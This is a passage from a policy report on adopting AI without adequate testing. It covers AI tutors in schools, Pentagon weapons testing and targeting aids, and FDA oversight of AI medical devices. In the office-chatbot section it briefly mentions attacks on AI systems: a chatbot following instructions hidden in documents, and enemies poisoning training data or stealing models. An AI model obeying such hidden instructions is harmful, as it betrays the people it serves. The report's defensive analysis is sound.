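| American middle school pupils | Mathematics software with or without an AI tutor | Gain on practised material only if pupils had to get three answers right in a row; no significant overall gain on a later test |
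| German middle school pupils | General chatbot or one with study prompts | Similar results |
| American college students | Immediate answers with explanations, or hints first | Immediate answers led to better scores |

The last result seems to contradict the Turkish trial, where the tutor that withheld answers did less harm. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than whether a tool withholds the answer. The Turkish tutor used guidance from teachers, while the hints in the American trial came from the AI.

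How students use a tool also seems to matter. In one American experiment, college students who mostly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones with its help, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote alone. Students who used chatbots to understand unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because students chose how to use the tool, and those who studied with it may have been more motivated.

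Another study compared text problems with graph problems on an online mathematics platform. Students can easily paste a text problem into ChatGPT, but a problem that depends on a graph is harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. On supervised tests, where cheating was harder, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. The researchers did not observe anyone using ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why practice time and test results would diverge between the two types of problem at that time.

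Tools for teachers can affect pupils too. In a Turkish trial, secondary teachers who received an AI assistant used it mostly to generate materials, which they changed very little. Their pupils became less motivated, though nobody had told them about the AI. Average test scores did not change significantly, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had previously been below average. An earlier English study found that AI cut teachers' preparation time with no detectable loss in the quality of their lesson plans. A school that measured only the time saved would have missed the effect on pupils.

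The evidence still has large gaps. Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and only five tested tools for pupils in American schools. Many have not yet been peer reviewed. The American studies that found lasting gains checked them only three days to a week later, so nobody knows whether several years with an AI tutor would leave pupils better or worse at mathematics. An article on Stanford's website, *AI is in nearly every classroom*, cites a 2026 OECD report as finding that gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when pupils lose access to AI.

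Such results do not support a general verdict on AI in schools, so neither adopting nor banning every AI product is a sensible policy. Officials have to ask for evidence about a particular tool, used in a particular way, with pupils of a similar age. That evidence should include a test taken without AI, because pupils' scores with AI can rise while they learn less.

The research also weakens the claim that testing takes too long. Researchers published 32 of the 52 studies in the nine months to June 2026. A school district can run a randomised trial of a tutoring program within a term and learn whether pupils remember more a few weeks later. Such a trial would miss slow harms, which is a reason to keep measuring after a wider rollout. Concern for the future workforce is also a reason to test, because if a tool leaves pupils worse at mathematics, adopting it nationwide weakens the workforce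 that the policy was meant to strengthen.

### New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), announced a one-year moratorium covering nearly 600,000 children, from two-year-olds in public programmes up to the eighth grade. Later that day, Los Angeles officials revealed that they had blocked generative AI on district devices for all of their students, roughly 378,000 according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

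Both districts had banned ChatGPT soon after its release and relented within months. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York proposed fairly permissive guidelines in March 2026 and shelved them after parents protested. Los Angeles had let students aged 13 and over use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use. Administrators there imposed the new ban on their own authority after the school board voted to limit screen time. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that board members learned of the ban at a committee meeting. They did not object to it, but one was uncomfortable that the board had never authorised it.

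The districts' plans for gathering evidence differ:

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Pupils up to eighth grade | All students, on district devices |
| What continues | Five tools in some high school classes, for at most 50,000 students | No general student use |
| What the district will study | The moratorium and the high school pilots | Teaching uses and safeguards |
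| Recommendations due | April 2027 | End of the 2026–27 school year |

New York City Public Schools' new review of classroom technology will cover a product's safety, its effect on teaching, earlier research and feedback from users. It will bar products that are not essential to learning. This is a large change in what vendors must show, since the district acknowledges that its existing review covers only privacy and data security. It also acknowledges that it still has to build the capacity to judge whether a product teaches well.

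The pilots may not provide that evidence. The district chose the five tools partly because students do their own thinking when using them, and it describes its plan for evaluating them as "limited". Critics quoted by Mills Rodrigo complain that it has not set measures for judging the tools. High schools must apply to take part, and those with the keenest teachers will probably do so. Students will also spend little time using the tools. They will use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for at most 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours in a school year, and less than that by the time recommendations are due in April.

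New York could fix much of this cheaply. If more classes apply than a pilot can take, the district could choose among them by lottery and give every class that applied the same test in the spring, without AI. With thousands of students in each group, it could detect even a modest effect. One expert told K-12 Dive that they hope the pilots will use local data to find out whether the tools improve results, which would require a fair comparison group.

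Los Angeles will learn less from its pause. According to K-12 Dive, the restrictions apply while the district reviews instructional use and safeguards. A committee can read other people's research during the review, but without a pilot it will have no results from the district's own classrooms. New York will also lack such results for younger children, because the district is studying the moratorium but not trying any tool below high school. As in the earlier model of a deployment decision, refusing a promising tool is less useful than testing it. A pause is useful mainly if someone runs the test during it or if others are about to publish results.

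There is still a case for not experimenting on young children, because an eight-year-old who lets a chatbot do the writing may miss a stage of learning that is hard to make up later. A district can reasonably start with teenagers and wait for reassuring results before it tries a tool on younger pupils, but it should specify which results would count as reassuring. Otherwise a moratorium may last only as long as parents are angry. National rollouts have a similar problem when they depend on a minister's enthusiasm. In Chicago, school board candidates are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

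Neither moratorium stops schools from teaching about AI. New York now requires every high school student to take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and risks, and its effects on careers. Students in career courses such as computer science may still use AI tools under supervision, and there are also exceptions for disabled students and those learning English. The head of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the career tools as preparation for work and asked for students to have more than an hour a week with them. A district can allow that without putting a chatbot into primary school reading lessons.

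### Pupils who use AI at home

The most common objection to the moratoriums is that pupils will use AI anyway. In a 2025 national survey by RAND, 54% of middle and high school students reported using AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. Los Angeles cannot stop students from using chatbots for homework on their own phones, although its filter still works when they log in to a district account. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, considers a ban very difficult to enforce even on school devices, because companies are building AI into so many ordinary programs. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, concludes that teaching pupils when to use AI may matter more than restricting it.

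Ross is probably right about older pupils, which supports teaching about AI but does not show that schools should buy AI products without evidence. Many teenagers play video games at home, but a school would still want to know whether a game taught history before giving it an hour a week. If pupils already use chatbots to do their homework, schools may have more reason to protect the time pupils spend practising without help.

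Home use of AI complicates trials of school AI tutors, because the pupils without the tutor may be using ChatGPT in the evenings. In that case, the trial measures what the tutor adds to the AI pupils already have, not the effect of using AI at all. That comparison is more useful to a district deciding whether to buy the tutor, provided researchers ask both groups what they use at home.

The objection also weakens the workforce argument for introducing AI in schools quickly. If most teenagers already practise with AI outside school, a year without it in mathematics lessons is unlikely to cause a national shortage of people who can use a chatbot. The pupils most likely to fall behind are those without a good device or a paid subscription at home. A district could offer them supervised AI sessions in the library while it tests whether the same tools should be used in lessons.

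## Defence procurement: testing treated as a barrier

The competitiveness argument is strongest for weapons, but a weapon that fails can kill the soldiers who rely on it or civilians nearby. Armed forces have therefore usually demanded more evidence before fielding equipment than schools have before buying software.

### What a new system normally has to pass

The American military calls its formal process for checking equipment "test and evaluation". In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic combat conditions to see whether it helps them fight. A radio may reach its specified range and still fail operational testing because soldiers wearing gloves cannot work the buttons.

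In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee operational testing. Congress acted after years of weapon failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, as the watchdog group POGO recounts in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. DOT&E approves test plans for the largest programmes and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. It cannot stop a weapon from entering service, but its reports make it harder to hide a weapon's faults.

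Software also needs an authority to operate, an official's permission, given after a security review, to run it on a military network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a study by a Navy officer (Courtney, 2026), puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer. In the Army, permission for an office network does not automatically extend to equipment in the field.

The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, covers accidents. Engineers list a system's hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, and remove or reduce as many as they can. An official must then accept the remaining risk, and greater risks need a more senior official. For software, the standard also considers how much the program controls, so a program that can fire a weapon by itself needs much more rigorous checking than one that only displays information.

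The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* sets specific rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Department of War's summary of the directive, a weapon must also have been shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions. Senior officials normally review such weapons before development and again before fielding.

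DOT&E also published a manual on testing AI in 2024. It tells testers to use data that the contractor did not use for training, since a model may do better on its training data than on new data. But the services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force program that predicts failures in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

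Only some of these requirements come from Congress:

| Requirement | Source | Can Pentagon officials waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major programmes | Statute | Not on their own authority |
| Authority to operate | Statute requires secure systems; policy sets the procedure | The procedure, but not the duty to keep systems secure |
| MIL-STD-882 | Military standard, which contracts can make binding | In principle |
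| AI test manual | Policy | In principle |
| Directive 3000.09 | Policy | Mostly; the directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review for urgent military need |

According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the law requires DOT&E to oversee operational testing of programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that it or the defence secretary designates. A commercial language model on an existing network will rarely cost enough to meet those thresholds. Testing of most military AI software therefore depends on rules that officials can waive.

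### Hegseth's orders of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

He also told them to eliminate "blockers", listing test and evaluation alongside data sharing, authorities to operate, contracting and hiring. In a speech three days later, he said that barriers in these areas were "now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth apparently counted testing rules among the obstacles, because the memo's list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The wording is still ambiguous,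 since a barrier to testing could also be a shortage of test ranges, and removing that barrier would mean more testing.

The memo set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also receives monthly progress reports on the department's main AI projects. The official who oversees the waivers therefore has a strong interest in those projects moving fast. Hegseth did not tell the board to record what a waived test might have revealed, or who accepted the risk of skipping it.

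Another order requires the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion". The rule makes sense because newer models are usually more capable and slow approval leaves troops with old ones. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular military task, so someone has to check. Courtney points out that 30 days is incompatible with an approval process that takes three to six months. The board can remove obstacles case by case, but he argues that the services also need a standing way to certify models, with different levels of assurance.

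Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity", and told the AI office to rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. A manager who spends two extra months on testing will immediately do worse on deployment velocity, while any failures that the testing prevents will not show up in the rankings. The memo also shifts the burden of proof on data sharing by giving anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data seven days to justify the refusal.

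### The evidence that Hegseth still wanted

The memo still requires evidence. Project leaders have to demonstrate progress every month, and the people who will use each system had to give a first demonstration within six months. The AI office must measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Decisions about which systems to fund or drop will depend mainly on these figures. Hegseth wanted feedback from troops "within days not years".

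Most of this evidence arrives after people have started using a system, and some of it reveals little about safety. A project team can choose favourable conditions for a demonstration, whereas an operational tester looks for conditions in which the system fails. High usage may mean that a tool is good or that commanders have ordered people to use it. The most useful measure would be the tool's effect on missions, provided that analysts could compare units that have it with units that don't.

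Hegseth also gave the AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", another main criterion for buying models. He was concerned about what he called ideological "tuning". A model that answers political questions neutrally can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The memo sets no maximum error rate for any use and does not require projects to report harm.

The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects contracts to depend more on how often vendors update their models and how well the models perform in use. This could work better than a checklist if officials measure performance well, but rewarding updates also gives vendors a reason to favour frequent releases over careful ones.

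### Requirements that pull the other way

President Trump's instructions on 5 June 2026 were more mixed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told national-security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but he also ordered rigorous measures to ensure that AI systems are secure and reliable, including "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Verification checks that a system meets its specifications, while validation checks that it does its intended job in the conditions where people will use it.

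Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That fairly describes its overall direction, but its order to test is binding on agencies. The order's weakness is that Trump did not specify how much testing must come before deployment or who decides whether the results are good enough. An agency could deploy a model, test it two months later and argue that it had complied.

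Trump gave the Pentagon until early September to update Directive 3000.09, and defence and intelligence leaders until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Standard methods could spare one service from repeating another's work. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and no revised version appears to be public.

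Congress had also given mixed instructions. The annual defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Many promote adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards. One requires the defence secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to write a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the duty to write this framework, but it may be able to waive the resulting standards for a particular project if they are only department policy.

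The act also created an alternative route through test and evaluation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology* lists this route among measures to promote emerging technologies. War on the Rocks explains that some software and fast-moving programmes may use it, but access is not guaranteed. The route therefore looks like a quicker way through testing rather than a stricter standard. It may still produce more knowledge than a waiver, because programmes that use it still have to be tested.

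### Cuts to the independent test office

The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), which was best placed to judge these tests, had already lost most of its staff. Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the department from fielding the best systems quickly. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, or about 0.04% of a defence budget of about $850 billion.

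Hegseth mentioned neither China nor AI in that memo. The cuts therefore seem to be part of a wider effort to make government cheaper and weapons programmes faster, not a clear example of race framing. They still affect AI because they leave fewer people to apply the office's manual on testing AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for the office's authorised civilian positions:

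| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some positions, especially in cybersecurity, which matters most for office software, but very few in land warfare. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though GAO attributes the drop to several factors, including the cuts.

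Hegseth was partly right about bureaucracy, since the changes streamlined some processes, according to the GAO summary. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The cuts also removed senior civilians, and junior analysts may find it hard to tell a general that a weapon doesn't work. The senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, according to findings quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

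Oversight by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, is especially thin for the programmes that move fastest. The middle tier of acquisition is a streamlined Pentagon route for fielding new equipment. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on this route. Two years earlier, the office had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of them.

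The Pentagon could also have made testing faster without making it weaker. In a separate report, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in repeated small steps and collecting user feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

### The best case for speed

American soldiers have died because procurement was slow. In February 2005, when roadside bombs were the main threat to American troops in Iraq, Marine commanders there urgently requested about 1,200 vehicles built to deflect blasts. The Pentagon did not order such vehicles in large numbers until 2007, after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them his top priority. Some of the troops who died in the meantime would probably have survived in these vehicles.

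But testing did not delay the vehicles. Gates later blamed officials who expected the war to end soon and wanted to protect the budgets of other programmes. Once he insisted on speed, the Pentagon tested the competing designs against explosions within months and rejected some of them. The case supports Hegseth's view that delay endangers soldiers, but it also shows that a military can still test equipment it needs urgently.

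The war in Ukraine provides a different argument for speed. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, at first hit its targets in Ukraine about 70% of the time. Six weeks later it hit them 6% of the time, because Russian forces had learned to jam its guidance. Even excellent testing before delivery would soon have been out of date. Drone makers face the same problem and often have to change their radios and software within weeks. In such a war, an army that needs six months to approve an update will be using equipment that the enemy has already learned to defeat.

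A made-up example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose enemy drones kill five soldiers a month in one brigade, and a new jammer has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it will prevent four of those deaths each month. Waiting for a three-month trial would then lead to about seven more deaths on average (0.6 × 4 × 3 = 7.2). If the jammer doesn't work, suppose two extra soldiers die because they trusted it, before the brigade notices the failure after a month. Skipping the trial would then lead to 0.8 extra deaths on average (0.4 × 2), so the commander should hand out the jammers at once.

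The result depends on there being a war. If nobody is attacking the brigade, the delay causes no deaths while the trial runs, although a war might begin before the trial ends. Approaching every trade-off "as if we were at war" therefore means counting deaths that delay may not be causing.

Fighting also provides evidence that an army at peace doesn't have. Ukrainian drone units upload video of their strikes, earn points for the hits that officials confirm and exchange the points for equipment. This scheme probably undercounts failures, since units have little reason to upload them, but it quickly shows which drones work. A peacetime force that copies Ukraine's speed without a similar source of results will change its equipment often but learn little from doing so, which is why it needs realistic tests more than Ukraine does.

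### Khlaaf and West's reply

Khlaaf and West argue that armed forces that relax their standards to win an AI race make themselves less secure. Part of their case is that safety engineers and AI companies often mean different things by "safety". Engineers consider a system safe if it does not harm people, the environment or important equipment beyond an acceptable level. AI companies often mean that a model follows its developers' intentions, or that criminals cannot easily misuse it. A model could meet both conditions and still mistranslate an intercepted phone call.

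The term "safety case" has changed in a similar way. Engineers use it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific environment. AI companies have used it for broader claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or specifying a particular use. Khlaaf and West worry that an officer who hears that a model has a safety case will assume it meets military standards.

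They also object to judging models by general benchmarks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on a set of puzzles is not evidence that a model can find an enemy headquarters.

The amount of testing needed also depends on the required level of safety. Khlaaf and West describe a scale that engineers use for protective systems, such as an automatic shutdown. The lowest level allows the system to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows less than 0.01%. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. Whether a month of testing is too short or longer than necessary therefore depends on the level chosen. Unlike Starr's nuclear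 limits, the January memo does not give a number for that level.

Khlaaf and West's argument about security is the most direct answer to race framing. An enemy may be able to tamper with the public data used to train a commercial model, or steal the model and study its weaknesses. If the military builds many tools on that model, one weakness can affect all of them. Khlaaf and West quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. If haste gives an enemy a way into American systems, it weakens the country's position, which undermines the race argument's premise that delay does more harm than failure.

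Other parts of their case are weaker. They give little attention to soldiers who die waiting for equipment. They reject human performance as a standard because AI makes different and less predictable mistakes. That is a good reason to look at more than average accuracy, but a commander choosing between software and exhausted analysts needs to know how often each is wrong. Their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is too strong for current models, but the worry behind it is reasonable in war, where an enemy will create decoys that the developers never saw.

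Khlaaf and West mostly blame AI companies for redefining safety, but in January 2026 the Pentagon redefined a related term, "responsible AI". Its 2022 strategy had described responsible AI as work that continues throughout a system's life, and had said a final check before fielding was not enough. According to Lopez, Hegseth said the term now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department. The new definition does not mention testing.

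### An office chatbot

In December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website that at first offered department staff a version of Google's Gemini. In the January memo he wrote that the site would give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models at all classification levels, including secret. If a supply officer uses such a chatbot to summarise a 40-page regulation and the summary is wrong, the officer or a colleague can usually find the mistake by checking the original, and it will rarely injure anyone.

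For office tasks, Hegseth's 30-day rule is reasonable. The department could keep 1,000 typical tasks with known answers and run each new model on them overnight. If the new model makes no more serious errors than the old one, staff can start using it and report problems. The Navy also has little reason to repeat a security review that the Air Force has just finished for the same model on a similar network, because the second review would add almost no evidence.

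Security needs stricter testing than writing quality, because nobody can undo a leak of secret plans. A chatbot that reads outside documents may also follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in them. The department can quickly approve a model that writes better and still require a security test before connecting it to sensitive files. It also needs a higher standard for AI agents that can order parts or change personnel records, since their mistakes can spread before anyone reads them.

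The department could give offices new features in random order to study cheaply whether the chatbot saves time or reduces errors. The memo requires the department to measure the effect on missions, which would cover such a study. But Hegseth did not require it to publish its measurements, and a count of users would not show whether the chatbot helps them work better.

### A targeting aid

The January memo applies the same approach to software that helps people decide whom to attack. One of its main projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A simpler program might mark possible missile launchers in drone video while an officer decides whether to fire.

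Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. A targeting program finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly marks 5% of the other vehicles. It will mark 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles, so almost three-quarters of the vehicles it marks are not launchers. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the program as about 95% accurate. Only a test with a realistic mixture of vehicles, in local weather and with local decoys, would reveal the problem before somebody fired at a wrongly marked vehicle.

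The officer provides some protection, but how much depends on the time and information available. An officer with 10 minutes and a second camera may catch most of the errors, while one with 20 seconds may just trust the program. Because a person makes the final decision, the program probably does not count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, and so would not need the senior review. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American standard of human judgement with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and none of the three specifies how many errors the person has to catch.

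Errors can also build up across programs. Khlaaf and West describe Israel's use of AI in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, recommend targets and estimate how many civilians an attack would endanger. One estimate relied on mobile phone signals, so it left out children without phones and people whose batteries had run out. If three such steps were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

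Public results from targeting aids in service are limited and mostly second-hand. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Researchers at Georgetown University reported later that year that about 20 people in the same corps could use Maven to do work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both reports may be right, since a program can be much faster than people but less accurate. Neither is an independent test, and the software has changed since.

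Khlaaf and West cite a +972 Magazine investigation of an Israeli program called Lavender. The magazine reported that officers checked several hundred of the people the program had marked as militants, found that it was right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is accurate, the officers did test the program, but their standard was too low, because about 100 of every 1,000 people on such a list would not be militants.

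The Pentagon can test a targeting aid without delaying its wartime use by years. Analysts could do their usual work while the program runs in the background and records the targets it would have suggested. Its mistakes would do no harm because nobody would act on the suggestions. A few weeks of busy operations might provide thousands of comparisons with the analysts' choices. The military could also keep a secret collection of labelled video and run every new version on it before release. Building the collection would take time, but each later test might take only a day or two. With both methods in place, even a 30-day rule might work for routine updates.

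The standard should also depend on what the program aims at. If it directs fire only at drones flying towards a base in open country, a mistake will usually waste ammunition, while a delay leaves soldiers exposed. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval is easier to justify for shooting down drones than for choosing which house to bomb, though testers would still need to check that the weapon can tell an enemy drone from a friendly helicopter.

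## Health care: AI tools and medical regulators

The FDA requires controlled trials for new drugs but much less evidence for most AI tools. The evidence a maker must provide depends on whether its program counts as a medical device and, if so, which of three routes it takes to market.

### Which software the FDA reviews

In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. So a general chatbot that its developer does not offer for diagnosis usually falls outside the definition, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

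In 2016 Congress also exempted some "clinical decision support", meaning software that advises health professionals. The agency explains the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A program has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood test result or published guidelines.
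3. It supports the decisions of a health professional, not those of a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

A diagnostic program that fails any of these conditions is a device. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays fails the first condition, even if a doctor carefully checks its results.

### Three routes to market

Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. For example, the maker of a program that marks possible lung tumours might show that the program performs as well as an older one on past scans, but would not have to show that patients live longer.

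Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that when the FDA clears a device because it is similar to an earlier one (the predicate), it may have cleared the predicate without rigorous clinical testing too, so small risks can build up over several generations of products. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices that contained no AI.

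The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. These devices have no predicate, so the maker has to show directly that the device is safe and effective. In 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it caught 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Makers of later devices can use a De Novo device as their predicate.

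The third route, premarket approval, is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials. Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668 went through 510(k) clearance, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

### How much evidence cleared devices have

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Just three of those trials had a main measure that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

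The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed many that hospitals ran after clearance. Some devices don't need a trial of this kind. For a program that sharpens MRI scans, a careful comparison of the images may be enough.

Other reviews found similar gaps. Lin and colleagues found randomised trial data for six of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, and data on patient outcomes for three. For nearly half, the FDA's public summary did not describe the study design, though the makers may have given the agency more than it published. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review of 903 devices, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the studies followed patients forward in time, and 2% were randomised. The article also reports that devices without clinical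 validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This suggests that even modest testing is useful, although companies that test their products may also be more careful in other ways.

The government therefore did not abandon a drug-like standard for AI in 2026, because it had never applied one.

### The changes of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support and on wellness products. It reissued the clinical decision support guidance on 29 January. Such guidance is not binding, but it shows companies how the agency interprets the law and when it intends to act.

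*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares the new versions of the FDA's guidance with the old ones. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single diagnosis or a risk score was a device. The FDA worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking further. It now chooses not to apply the device rules to such software, a policy called "enforcement discretion", if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a company doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell doctors a program that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still needs permission if the program predicts a heart attack within 24 hours.

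The wellness guidance went further by allowing a wristband that estimates blood pressure to count as a wellness product if its maker does not offer it for diagnosing or managing a disease. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent the company WHOOP a warning letter about a wristband with this function.

On 7 January the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), considers the changes a significant shift, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the FDA kept its overall approach. Each is right about part of the market. Most AI devices are programs that read scans, and these still need clearance, but companies whose software works from notes and test results can now avoid review more easily.

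### A diagnosis tool before and after

Suppose a company makes a program that reads patients' symptoms and blood test results and alerts a family doctor when they point to an underactive thyroid. No other diagnosis fits those results, the case is not urgent, and the doctor can see which results led to the suggestion. The table compares the evidence the company needed before January 2026 with what it needs now.

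| Part of the bar | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show it | The company, to the FDA | The company, to doctors and any hospital that asks |
| What kind of evidence | Similarity to a cleared product, or direct evidence of safety and effectiveness if there was none; usually accuracy on past patient records | A plain-language account of the inputs, the general method, the data and the validation results |
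| How much | Enough to satisfy FDA reviewers, though rarely a trial | No set minimum |
| When | Before sale, with reports of injuries afterwards | With the product; apparently no duty to report injuries to the FDA |
| Who judges | The FDA | The company, then each doctor |

The FDA would probably not have required a trial, so little trial evidence is lost. The bigger change is that nobody outside the company checks its accuracy figures before patients depend on them. The company also seems to be freed from reporting injuries, because when the FDA declines to enforce device rules, it generally declines to enforce all of them, not only the requirement for review before sale. The company therefore has to provide less evidence before deployment without having to provide more afterwards.

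A good argument for changing the old rule was that the company could have avoided review without making its program any safer. The rule already exempted programs that listed several possible diagnoses, so the company could have added two unlikely diseases to its program's suggestion, though this would have made the program more annoying to use.

But the new rule relies heavily on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, and doctors are not very good at this. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of patients' sudden breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. When they saw suggestions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell to about 62%. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model hardly helped. Plain-language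 explanations might work better, but a company can now sell the thyroid program without testing whether they do.

### The reasons officials gave

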